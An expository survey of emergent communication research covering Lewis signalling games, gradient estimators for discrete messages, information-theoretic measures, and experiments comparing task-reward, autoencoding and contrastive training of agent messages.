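# Emergent communication between learning agents: task success, informativeness and complexity as training objectives

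## Signalling games and the three quantities a message can be trained for

Emergent communication is the study of how agents without a shared language develop one. In the usual experiment, a researcher builds two neural networks, gives one information that the other needs for the task, links them by a channel that carries a few symbols, and rewards both when the task goes well. The researcher doesn't assign meanings to the symbols. After enough rounds, the symbols often carry information, and much of the field's work is identifying what that information is.

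The speaker sends the message and the listener acts on it (many papers call them the sender and receiver). Their protocol consists of the speaker's learned way of turning what it sees into messages and the listener's way of using them.

The information a protocol carries depends on what the training rewards. A designer can reward success at the task, called utility, or informativeness, which is how well the listener can recover what the speaker knew, regardless of the task. Either reward can be combined with a penalty for complexity, roughly the number of bits the speaker uses. Utility and complexity have fairly settled definitions, but informativeness has several, and they can rank the same two protocols in opposite orders.

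### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*, which addressed an old puzzle. If words get their meaning by convention, and a convention is a kind of agreement, people would have needed a language to agree on the first words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis answered the puzzle with a theory of convention that requires no agreement, explicit or tacit.

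Skyrms (2008) describes the standard form of the game in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Nature picks a state of the world at random. The speaker sees the state and sends a signal, which initially has no meaning. The listener sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act. Both players get 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise, so their interests coincide completely.

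The simplest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses, has two states, two signals (a and b) and two acts. The speaker can use a for state 1 and b for state 2, or the reverse, and either arrangement works perfectly if the listener interprets the signals the same way. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, and in that sense the meaning of a signal is purely conventional. Lewis called a perfect arrangement a signalling system. Any reshuffling of the signals turns one signalling system into another, so a game with three states, signals and acts has six signalling systems, and a game with ten of each has more than three million.

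There are also poor arrangements that neither player can improve alone. Suppose the speaker sends the same signal whatever it sees. The listener can then do no better than ignore the signal and choose the act that suits the most probable state, so the speaker gains nothing by varying the signal. Skyrms calls this a pooling equilibrium. With three or more states, pooling can also be partial. For example, the speaker may use one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3, leaving the third signal unused.

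Lewis's players were people, a "communicator" and an "audience" in the terms that *Communication and Representation* (2020) reports, and he assumed that they chose their policies rationally and with common knowledge of the situation. Skyrms dropped that assumption and replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts. The game then requires only a process by which the results of past behaviour change the rules for future behaviour, and training a neural network is such a process. The survey *Emergent language* (2025) credits Lewis's game with extensively shaping computer science research on the subject, and Boldt and Mortensen (2025) again start from a signalling game in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*.

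### Picking out the item, or reproducing it

Machine-learning researchers mostly play Lewis's game in one of two forms, which differ in what the listener has to do with the message.

In a discrimination game, the listener receives the message and a set of candidates, and must identify the speaker's target among them. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) formalise this game in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. The target sits at a random position among *d* candidates, and the other *d* − 1, the distractors, are drawn independently from the same pool of inputs. The listener outputs a probability for each position, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The number of distractors and how the designer selects them strongly affect the resulting protocol. For example, if the target is a dog and the distractors are nine lorries,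 a message meaning "animal" is enough to identify it.

In a reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates to choose from and must reproduce the speaker's input from the message alone. Philosophers and linguists know a similar game, which *Reasoning in Reference Games* calls an interpretation game. In it, the listener's possible acts are the possible states, and both players score 1 if the listener names the actual state.

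Researchers score reconstruction in two ways. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) have the listener spread probability over all possible objects, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Ben Zion and colleagues have the listener output a single point in the input space, and the loss is the squared distance from that point to the truth. They chose this because an explicit probability distribution over something like images is not always feasible, and because a likelihood score ignores how close a wrong answer is. If the true value is 0, a guess of 1 has a squared-distance loss of 1 and a guess of 11 has a loss of 121. The likelihood loss depends only on the probability given to 0, however the rest is distributed.

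### How networks learn through a discrete channel

A neural network learns by gradient descent. Backpropagation computes, working backwards from the output, how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and training then adjusts every weight to reduce the loss. A discrete message blocks the gradient to the speaker. A small change in the speaker's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and at the rare points where the symbol does change, the derivative is undefined. Backpropagation still works for the listener, since everything it does with the message can be smooth, but researchers need a substitute for the speaker's missing gradient.

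The oldest in common use is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The speaker draws a message *m* at random from its current probabilities $S_\theta(m \mid x)$, where *x* is what it sees and *θ* stands for its weights. The pair plays the round and collects a reward *R*. Training then makes that message more likely for that input if the reward beat a baseline *b*, and less likely if it fell short. The rule follows from an identity:

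$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log S_\theta(m\mid x)\big]$$

The updates therefore point in the right direction on average. The baseline changes only the noise around that average, and *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) derives the baseline that minimizes this noise for a binary unit. Noise is still the method's weakness, because a single reward is the only signal about which of the speaker's many choices helped.

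Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace the hard choice with a soft one. Say the speaker gives symbol *i* the probability $\pi_i$. Adding a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) to each $\log \pi_i$ and taking the largest total is an exact way of drawing a symbol. Taking the largest is the step that blocks the gradient, so Jang and colleagues put a smooth function in its place:

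$$y_i \;=\; \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a blend of symbols, and the temperature *τ* controls how evenly they are mixed. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on one symbol, but the gradients are noisy. At high temperatures the gradients are less noisy, but the listener trains on mixtures it will never receive in use. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature, lower it to a small value above zero, and use single symbols at test time.

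The straight-through estimator is cruder. The speaker emits a hard symbol on the forward pass, and the backward pass copies the gradient across as if the hard step were the identity function. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it "clearly a biased estimator". The gradient has the right sign with one layer of units, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers. The estimator still worked well in their tests. It can be combined with the soft choice by using hard symbols on the forward pass and Gumbel-Softmax gradients on the backward pass. It also works for speakers that pick the nearest entry in a learned codebook of vectors, a design called vector quantization.

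Gumbel-Softmax did better than REINFORCE in two comparisons, only the second of which involved communication. Jang and colleagues trained a generative model of handwritten digits with categorical hidden variables and got a test loss of 110.6 for REINFORCE, 107.8 for the straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax and 101.5 for plain Gumbel-Softmax (lower is better). *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on a task in which a speaker had to pass on an 8-bit number to a listener who already knew some of the bits. More than half of the Gumbel-Softmax runs succeeded, against about a fifth of the REINFORCE runs.

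The comparison isn't clean, though, because the REINFORCE pairs got credit only when every bit was right, while the Gumbel-Softmax pairs had a graded loss. A hybrid that trained the speaker as in REINFORCE, but the listener with ordinary backpropagation and the graded loss, also succeeded more than half the time. So the speaker's estimator probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Samiei Paqaleh, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, still name REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax as the typical choices, but complain that both limit the stability and scalability of training.

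### Counting bits

A small example illustrates the measures. Four items lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the speaker sees one of them, each with probability 1/4. The listener must say whether the item is outer (0 or 11) or inner (1 or 10), and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Entropy measures how uncertain something is before anyone looks. For an item *X* with probabilities *p(x)*,

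$$H(X) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With four equally likely items this comes to 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the item. Conditional entropy, $H(X\mid M)$, is the uncertainty that remains on average once the listener has the message *M*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;M) \;=\; H(X) - H(X\mid M)$$

If the speaker uses one word for two of the items and another word for the other two, each message leaves two equally likely items. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(M) - H(M\mid X)$. When the speaker always uses the same message for the same input, $H(M\mid X)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the messages. Kharitonov and colleagues use this shortcut in their measurements.

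The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same things:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as *Q* gives less probability to items that are likely under *P*. If *P* puts all its probability on item 0 and *Q* splits its probability evenly between items 0 and 1, the divergence is 1 bit. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes the value, so the divergence is not a true distance.

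### Utility, complexity and informativeness

In 2022 Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, put the three candidate quantities side by side in one framework. Utility is the expected reward on the task,

$$\text{utility} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(x,y)\big],$$

where *y* is the listener's action and *U* the reward for taking it when the speaker's input is *x*. In the four-item case, utility is the share of rounds in which the listener correctly says outer or inner.

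Complexity is the mutual information between the speaker's input and its message, $I(X;M)$. A vocabulary of *K* words caps it at $\log_2 K$ bits, but a larger vocabulary does not always raise it. If each of the four items has two interchangeable words and the speaker chooses between them by coin toss, the vocabulary doubles to eight words and the entropy of the messages rises to 3 bits, but complexity stays at 2 bits because the coin toss carries no information about the item. Complexity is also an average over all inputs. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) objects that once training has fixed the level of complexity, a speaker cannot raise it for an input that needs finer distinctions.

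Informativeness takes more setting up. Tucker and colleagues suppose that the speaker does not have the bare item in mind but a belief $B_x$, a probability distribution that allows for the speaker's own uncertainty. Someone who glances at a reddish-orange chip has a rough idea of its colour and not an exact coordinate. On hearing *m*, the listener forms its own belief $\hat B_m$ by averaging the beliefs the speaker might have had, each weighted by its probability given the message. Informativeness is then high when the two beliefs are close:

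$$\text{informativeness} \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(B_x \,\|\, \hat B_m)\big]$$

If the speaker is completely certain of the item, the divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true item, and its average is exactly $H(X\mid M)$. Rita and colleagues derive the same expression as the loss in their reconstruction game when the listener is the best possible one for its speaker. Informativeness and complexity are then the same quantity apart from a constant, so a speaker can raise one only by raising the other. They are no longer equivalent when beliefs overlap, because confusing two items that the speaker could hardly tell apart reduces informativeness only slightly.

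Computing that divergence is impractical in large domains, so Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, use mean squared reconstruction error as a proxy in training, as the 2022 paper did. If the speaker's uncertainty is Gaussian noise around the true input, half that error plus a constant is an upper bound on the expected divergence. Reducing the error therefore lowers the bound, but how tight the bound is depends on the code.

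### Four codes for four items

The table gives four ways of naming the items at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11. Squared error is calculated for a listener that guesses the average position of the items that share the word it heard, which is the guess that minimises the error.

| Code | Items that share a word | Complexity (bits) | Mean squared reconstruction error | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
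| Silence | 0, 1, 10, 11 | 0 | 25.25 | 0.5 |
| Near items share a word | 0, 1 / 10, 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Task code | 0, 11 / 1, 10 | 1 | 25.25 | 1 |
| One word each | 0 / 1 / 10 / 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under the second code, a listener that hears the word for 0 and 1 guesses 0.5 and is off by half a unit. But each word covers one outer and one inner item, so the listener does no better than chance on the task. With the task code, the listener gets every round right. However, the items covered by each of its two words have an average position of 5.5, so a listener estimating the item's position guesses 5.5 whichever word it hears, just as it would with no message.

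Both codes carry one bit of mutual information. They also tie in the likelihood form of the reconstruction game, where the best listener's loss is 1 bit for each, and in a discrimination game with one distractor, where Ben Zion and colleagues show that the best achievable loss depends only on how often the speaker uses each word. Squared error separates the two by a factor of about a hundred, in favour of the code that groups neighbours. Utility separates them in the other direction. Someone who says that one of these codes is "more informative" has not yet said anything that another person could dispute, because the answer depends on whether the measure counts bits, distance, or bits about the outer-or-inner question. (There is a third way to pair the items, 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. It also carries one bit, leaves an error of 25 and fails at the task, and mutual information rates it as highly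 as the others.)

Tucker and colleagues' 2025 paper has a continuous version of the same conflict. A passenger who has only two words tells an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is going straight, the best two words are "straight" and "veering". If the driver should be able to recover the angle, the best two words each cover half the circle. Different ways of halving the circle can be equally good for recovering the angle, but one gives the driver some help in keeping straight and another is the worst possible for that purpose.

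Belief-based informativeness can agree with a distance measure or with a simple count of bits, depending on how precisely the speaker perceives its input. If the speaker's perception has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, it can barely tell 0 from 1 but never confuses 1 with 10. The expected divergence is then about 0.16 bits for the code that groups neighbours and 1.00 bits for the task code, compared with 1.16 bits for silence. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the two one-bit codes tie again, at 1 bit each.

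The squared-error ceiling, by contrast, is close to the true figure for only one of the two codes. At a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.18 bits for the neighbour code, which is nearly right, but about 18 bits for the task code, where the true figure is 1. Training on squared error therefore pushes an agent away from the task code far more strongly than training on informativeness itself would, and by this measure the task code is no better than silence.

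## The case for training on task success alone

The simplest position is that task reward is enough as a training objective. One agent sends a message to change what another agent does, so the message's value is how much it improves the listener's decisions, and the reward already measures that. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016) generalized this view in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*. They proposed a "utilitarian" definition of understanding, on which an agent understands a language only if it can use that language to accomplish its goals, so success at communicating reduces to success at tasks. They complained that researchers who trained models on linguistic objectives from fixed datasets often treated language as an end in itself.

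Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about communication technology in *Effective Communications*. Shannon and Weaver distinguished three questions: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the meaning, and how effectively they change the receiver's conduct. Most of the technology deals only with accuracy, so Tung and colleagues trained directly for conduct. In their example, a guide sees a grid with a treasure on it and sends signals over a noisy channel to a scout, who moves but cannot see the grid. The pair loses a point for every step and gains ten at the treasure. A standard code treats all transmission errors as equally bad, but if noise turns "two steps right" into "one step right", the scout loses very little. Training the signals and the moves together gave substantially better results than handling them separately, and the resulting codes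 can differ greatly from codes built for reliable transmission.

### What a message is worth to a decision

Decision theory has an exact measure for this. van Rooy (2003) applied it to questions and answers, arguing that whether an answer settles a question depends on the decision the questioner faces. Write $EU(a)$ for the utility the listener expects from act *a* before the message and $EU(a\mid m)$ for what it expects after message *m*. The value of the message, in the form that *Merin–Van Rooy Bridge* gives, is the best expected utility with it minus the best expected utility without it:

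$$V(m) \;=\; \max_a EU(a\mid m) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

A single message can have negative value. Take the four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 again, and suppose that a correct "outer" pays 1 but a correct "inner" pays only 0.4. Before any message the listener should say "outer" and expects 0.5. A message that reveals an inner item cuts this to 0.4, so its value is −0.1, while a message that reveals an outer item has a value of 0.5. The average over both is 0.2. The average can never fall below zero, because a listener can always act as if it had heard nothing:

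$$\sum_m P(m)\max_a EU(a\mid m)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_m P(m)\,EU(a\mid m)\;=\;\max_a EU(a)$$

With the original payoffs, where either correct answer earns 1, the listener's expected payoff without a message is 0.5. The task code raises this to 1, so its average value is 0.5. A code that gives each item its own word has the same value but uses twice as many bits. The code that groups neighbours leaves the expected payoff at 0.5, so its value is 0.

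The quantity subtracted in the formula is the same for every protocol. If the listener makes the best use of what it hears, expected reward is therefore the average value of the messages plus a constant, and the two measures rank protocols in the same order. The core of the case for training on task success alone is that reward is then not a proxy for the value of the messages.

Informativeness is a special case of task success. Suppose the listener states a probability for each item, and its reward is the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best expected reward is $-H(X)$ without a message and $-H(X\mid M)$ with one, and the difference is the mutual information. If the listener instead names a position and is penalized by the squared error, the code that groups neighbours is worth 25 and the task code is worth nothing. So a designer who wants the listener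 to recover the speaker's input can make that the task. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which models a speaker who answers "why?" questions to improve the listener's actions, stresses that the decision problems can be very abstract.

### What an extra term can cost

Any term added to the reward can change which protocol is best. Suppose the speaker has only two words, and the designer subtracts λ times the squared reconstruction error from the reward. The task code then scores 1 − 25.25λ, and the code that groups neighbours scores 0.5 − 0.25λ. When λ exceeds 0.02, the code that groups neighbours scores higher, even though it leaves the listener guessing at the task.

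A price on complexity does damage more gradually. A speaker using the task code can save bits by sometimes sending the wrong word at random. If each bit costs β, the error rate that maximises reward minus cost is

$$\varepsilon \;=\; \frac{1}{1+2^{1/\beta}}$$

The ideal speaker sends the wrong word about once in a thousand rounds at β = 0.1 and once in five at β = 0.5, and the error rate stays above zero for any positive β.

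However, reconstruction conflicts with task success only when the speaker has too few words. A speaker with four words can name every item, which earns full reward and leaves no reconstruction error, so the extra term does not reduce task success. The objection to adding informativeness as an objective is strongest when the channel is too narrow to convey everything the speaker knows.

### The first deep networks trained this way

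In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave agents a shared reward and a narrow channel, and compared two ways of learning. In the first, RIAL, each agent's network estimates the future reward from every available action, including sending a message. In the second, DIAL, the agents exchange noisy real-valued signals during training, so that gradients can flow from the listener back to the speaker. After training, a threshold turns each signal into a bit.

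"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" includes a game that directly tests whether reward leads players to send the most useful information. Each of two players sees a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, sends the other player one bit, and then chooses between two actions. The choice wins or loses 2 points depending on the player's own colour and whether the other's digit is odd or even, and wins or loses another point depending on the other's colour and whether the player's own digit is odd or even. A player who receives no message averages zero. The reward formula implies that a bit about odd or even is worth an average of 2 points to the player who receives it, and a bit about colour is worth 1. Receiving both bits would still be worth only 2, because the player has one action and should always choose the one that wins the 2 points. The paper's DIAL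 method reached the optimal protocol when the players shared one set of network weights, but its RIAL method settled on poorer ones.

In the same year, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) moved to photographs in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Both players saw the same two images, drawn from 463 kinds of object, and the speaker, who knew which was the target, sent one symbol. The players were trained only on whether the listener picked the right image. After 50,000 rounds of training, the pairs succeeded in 99% to 100% of test games. One speaker design used only two symbols even when a hundred were available. In principle, two symbols are sufficient because one bit is enough to indicate which of two visible images has more of some property.

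Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, added movement over time. A speaker knew the colour of the correct landmark out of three, and a listener had to travel there. The reward depended on the listener's distance from the landmark. They gave each agent a critic, a second network that estimates how good the agent's actions are, and gave the critics every agent's observations and actions during training. The listener reached the landmark 84.0% of the time, against 32.0% for the same algorithm when each critic received only its own agent's observations and actions.

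### Simple protocols without a price on bits

In two games, Kharitonov and colleagues found that agents trained on reward alone mostly don't send far more than the listener needs, even though a code with one word for each item would earn the same reward as the task code. This is the best evidence that a designer can leave complexity out of the objective.

The first game, Guess Number, is the task with a random 8-bit number that was also used to compare training methods. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary, which has 1,024 symbols in the main experiments. The listener already has *k* of the bits and must output all eight. If *k* is 5, eight symbols are enough, one for each setting of the three missing bits, but the speaker could also use a different symbol for each of the 256 numbers. Both protocols earn full reward, although the first has 3 bits of complexity and the second has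 8.

A chain of inequalities gives the range in which a successful protocol must fall. Let *X* be the speaker's input, *M* the message, *K* what the listener already has, *A* its answer and *L* the correct answer:

$$H(X)\;\ge\;H(M)\;\ge\;H(M\mid K)\;\ge\;H(A\mid K)\;\approx\;H(L\mid K)$$

The first step holds because the trained speaker always sends the same message for the same input, and a function of a variable cannot have more entropy than the variable. The second holds because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. The third holds because the answer is a function of the message once *K* is fixed. The last step is approximate and holds only for pairs that have learned the task, whose answers nearly always match the correct ones. In Guess Number, the chain shows that the message entropy is between 8 − *k* and 8 bits.

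The trained protocols stayed close to the bottom of that range. Message entropy rose steadily with the number of bits the listener lacked, although the speaker saw the same kind of input in every version of the game. This happened with Gumbel-Softmax, REINFORCE, and the hybrid of REINFORCE and backpropagation. The result is more striking for the last two because those runs included a small bonus for randomness in the speaker's choice of symbol, which pushes entropy up. Without the bonus, training tended to fail.

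The second game used images of two handwritten digits side by side. Kharitonov and colleagues divided the hundred possible two-digit numbers into equal classes, from 2 to 100 of them, and the listener had to name the class without seeing the image. Success requires at least 1 bit with two classes and about 6.6 bits with a hundred, while the vocabulary allowed up to 10 bits. Entropy again tended to stay close to the minimum, apparently because the speaker classified the image and sent only the label. The listener may have been too simple a network to do more than read out a label, so the researchers gave it two more layers. Entropy still followed the minimum closely, though it was slightly higher in three of the seven versions.

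The pressure toward simple protocols probably comes from the noisy discrete channel and the difficulty of coordinating many symbols across it, since the reward is the same for a simple and an elaborate protocol. In Gumbel-Softmax training, lower temperatures, which make the training messages more like single symbols, consistently gave lower entropy. The researchers then gave every training image a random label from ten classes, so that the pair could do well only by memorising images and passing a lot of information. Networks joined by a continuous connection learned the random labels almost perfectly within 150 passes through the data. After 200 passes, pairs trained at a temperature of 10 had reached 80% accuracy, while pairs trained at a temperature of 1 were still well below 20%. The reward sets the minimum information a protocol must carry, and the channel probably keeps the protocol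 near that minimum. Designers who train on reward over a continuous channel shouldn't expect equally simple protocols.

Guess Number also has an exception, when *k* is 8. The listener then has the whole number, so the minimum entropy is zero, yet the messages carried considerable information. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages so that each listener received one meant for a different number, and accuracy hardly changed. The listener was ignoring the messages, so they didn't affect the reward and the speaker had no pressure to simplify them.

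These entropy figures come only from successful runs, those with above 99% training accuracy in Guess Number or 98% validation accuracy with the images. About one REINFORCE run in five qualified. Selecting successful runs rules out protocols with entropy much below the minimum, since they would fail at the task, but it doesn't by itself explain why so few are far above it. In the runs traced through training, entropy fell towards the minimum when it started above and rose when it started below, which suggests that training itself moves entropy towards the minimum. Still, if elaborate protocols are harder to coordinate, some of the discarded runs may have failed for that reason, in which case the selection would favour simple protocols.

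It is less certain how far this tendency extends. With messages of several symbols, entropy rose further above the minimum as the number of possible messages grew. In the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, a second design of speaker, built to compare the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols when two would have been enough. An analysis of when the speaker used each symbol showed that most were not synonyms. The reward was identical, so the difference came from the network's architecture. However, Chaabouni and colleagues (2021) reported that networks trained only to discriminate between colours developed efficient names for them.

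### Other tasks and outside readers

The decision-theoretic argument is sound for a task that is fixed and known in advance, provided that the agents can learn from its reward. It compares the protocols that agents might end up with, but doesn't cover whether training will find the best one or what happens if the task changes. If the listener in the four-item game must instead say whether the item is on the left (0 or 1) or the right (10 or 11), retraining the listener won't help, because the speaker's words in the task code don't contain the answer. A code with one word for each item would still contain it, but that code earned no more reward on the original task, and if Kharitonov and colleagues are right, training tends to drift towards the simpler code. The evidence that makes a complexity penalty look unnecessary is also evidence that reward-trained messages will leave out whatever the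 current task doesn't need.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) measures a related problem in simulations of speakers who already have a language. Each of nine objects has a shape and a colour, which each add to or subtract from the object's value. The listener chooses among three of the objects after the speaker makes one claim, true or false, such as that green is worth 2. The listener's average reward was 0.539 when the speaker made only true claims. It was 1.28 when the speaker maximised the listener's expected reward on the choice at hand, and 36% of that speaker's claims were true. But when the listener used the beliefs it had formed from that speaker's claims to choose from other sets of three objects, its average reward fell to 0.522.

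That drop is less damaging than it looks, because the simulated speakers picked their messages with some randomness. When the reward-driven speaker always sent its best message, it scored 0.710 on other sets, better than the truthful speaker. The truthful speaker was a weak baseline, though, since all true claims were equally informative by its measure and it chose among them at random. Widening the task helped much more. A speaker that optimised over all nine objects at once scored 0.949 on the sets of three. When it always sent its best message, it scored 1.28 and all its claims were true.

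A defender of reward can therefore reply that training on a broader task would make messages less narrow. Kharitonov and colleagues likewise conclude that agents will develop rich protocols only when varied challenges demand them. The reply works to the extent that the designer can list the future tasks, or at least sample from them, because reward can't be averaged over tasks that nobody has thought of.

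Training on task success alone is harder to defend when people want to read the messages. Reshuffling the symbols leaves the reward unchanged as long as the listener adjusts, so the training doesn't favour symbols that an outsider could interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes reward-trained protocols as often brittle and hard to debug or trust, and as needing a lot of experience to learn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls emergent protocols typically undesirable among agents built on language models, because people need to understand what the agents tell each other.

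In 2016, Gauthier and Mordatch proposed putting agents that already speak English, or a simplified version of it, into the environment and having them cooperate only when the learner addresses them in that language. The learner then acquires the language because its goals depend on it, and task success remains the only objective. However, the designer must supply a competent speaker for every language that outsiders are supposed to understand.

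## The case for training messages to be informative

A designer can also train the speaker so that a listener can recover what the speaker knows, whatever the task. The main advantage is that a message that identifies the speaker's input can be reused for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

The speaker may also learn sooner. Under task reward, it gets no useful feedback until it happens to send a helpful message and the listener happens to act on it. If the speaker is instead trained to make its input recoverable from its messages, every message gives it an error to reduce, even before the pair has earned any reward.

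### When one signal is better for every task

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem. Let *M* and *N* be two signals about the same item *x*. *M* is at least as good as *N* for every problem exactly when someone who sees only *M* could produce *N* by adding noise. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities $G(n\mid m)$ such that, for every *x*,

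$$P(n\mid x) \;=\; \sum_m G(n\mid m)\,P(m\mid x)$$

A listener who receives *M* can use *G* to generate a word of *N* and then act as it would have on hearing that word, so it can do at least as well with *M* as with *N*. The converse is harder to prove: if no such *G* exists, a listener can do better with *N* than with *M* on some decision problem.

Merging words is one way of adding noise. In the example with items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, merging words can turn a code with one word for each item into any of the other codes, so that code is at least as good as the others for every task. But adding noise can't turn the task code (0 and 11 against 1 and 10) into the neighbour code (0 and 1 against 10 and 11) or the reverse, since each is perfect for a question on which the other is no better than chance.

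A code can carry more bits than the task code and still lead to more mistakes on the task. Suppose a speaker has one word for 0, one for 1, and a third for both 10 and 11. This code carries 1.5 bits, half a bit more than the task code. A listener who has to say "outer" or "inner" is always right with the task code, but only three quarters of the time with this one.

Mutual information does support a weaker guarantee. Suppose that rewards in every task lie between 0 and 1, and that the listener acts as if the most probable item were the true one. Compared with knowing the item, the listener loses nothing when this guess is right and at most 1 when it is wrong. By a standard inequality, the probability of a wrong guess is at most half of $H(X\mid M)$ in bits. On any task, the listener therefore loses on average at most half a point per missing bit. The three-word code leaves half a bit of uncertainty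 and never falls more than 0.25 short of full knowledge, while the task code can fall 0.5 short, as it does on left and right. A designer who knows nothing about future tasks therefore has some reason to prefer more bits, though the code with more bits may do worse on the task that actually comes up.

### Autoencoded messages

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) use the compressed version as the message. Each agent sees an image, which one network turns into 128 numbers. A second network compresses these into a message of ten binary symbols, and a decoder reconstructs the 128 numbers from the message. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through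 the discrete step. Other agents receive the message one time step later and learn from reward how to use it.

The speaker's reconstruction loss doesn't depend on how the listener responds. But reward may still influence what the messages describe, because the agent's policy uses the same image network.

Lin and colleagues tried this in three games. In the image game, two agents each saw a photograph from one of ten classes and had to name the class of the other's photograph. In the doors game, two agents earned a reward of 1 if they opened a red door before a blue one, and nothing otherwise. In the goal game, three agents with a limited view searched a grid for a goal square. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

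| Messages | Image game (reward) | Doors game (reward) | Goal game (steps, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Trained on reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Trained on reward, with added terms for informative speaking and attentive listening | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoded | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |
| Entire hidden state of the policy network | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |

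The last row is meant as an upper bound, since those agents could broadcast their policy network's entire last hidden layer as unrounded numbers, but agents that sent ten binary symbols did about as well.

When the messages were trained on reward as well as informativeness, scores fell in the image and doors games and stayed about the same in the goal game. Neither longer training nor alternating between the two objectives made a difference. The researchers suspect that the reward introduces conflicting updates and makes an already noisy learning problem noisier.

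### Contrastive messages

An autoencoded message describes one agent's view at one moment. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, train messages to identify the situation that the agents share. Their loss has no decoder. It pulls together messages that any of the agents sent at around the same time in the same episode, and pushes them away from other messages. For a message *m*, which here is a list of four continuous numbers, the loss is

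$$-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\log\frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k\in K}\exp(m\cdot k/\eta)}$$

*H* contains the messages from nearby time steps of the same episode, *K* contains all the other messages in the batch, and the temperature *η* controls how sharply the loss separates them. As with autoencoding, reward trains the rest of the agent but not the part that produces messages.

The researchers compared the methods in a game where four predators that can't see each other must surround two prey. Contrastive agents caught both prey in 66.67% of test games, autoencoding agents in 51.67%, agents without messages in 48.33%, and agents trained with DIAL, which passes reward gradients from listener to speaker, in 33.34%. Each figure comes from 60 games, so the contrastive agents succeeded in nine more games than the autoencoding agents, which succeeded in two more than the agents without messages.

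Tests of what the messages contain give clearer results. In a harder version of the goal game, Lo and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the goal's rough location from messages sent by agents that could see it. The classifier was right 91% of the time with contrastive messages, 76% with autoencoded ones and 68% with DIAL's, where chance is 20%. Contrastive messages probably did best because the goal stays in place during an episode and moves between episodes, so its location helps to tell episodes apart, which the contrastive loss rewards. Results from a weaker, one-layer classifier fit that explanation. It was better at reading the goal's location from contrastive messages, but worse at reading whether the agent could currently see the goal (88%, against 96% for autoencoded messages).

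Contrastive agents also came closest to sharing a single protocol. When the researchers gave different agents the same observations in the goal game, the average similarity of their messages was 0.92, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.85 for autoencoding and 0.50 for DIAL. This agreement applied only to agents that had trained together. Groups made up of agents from separate contrastive runs needed about 469 of the 512 steps allowed to finish the game.

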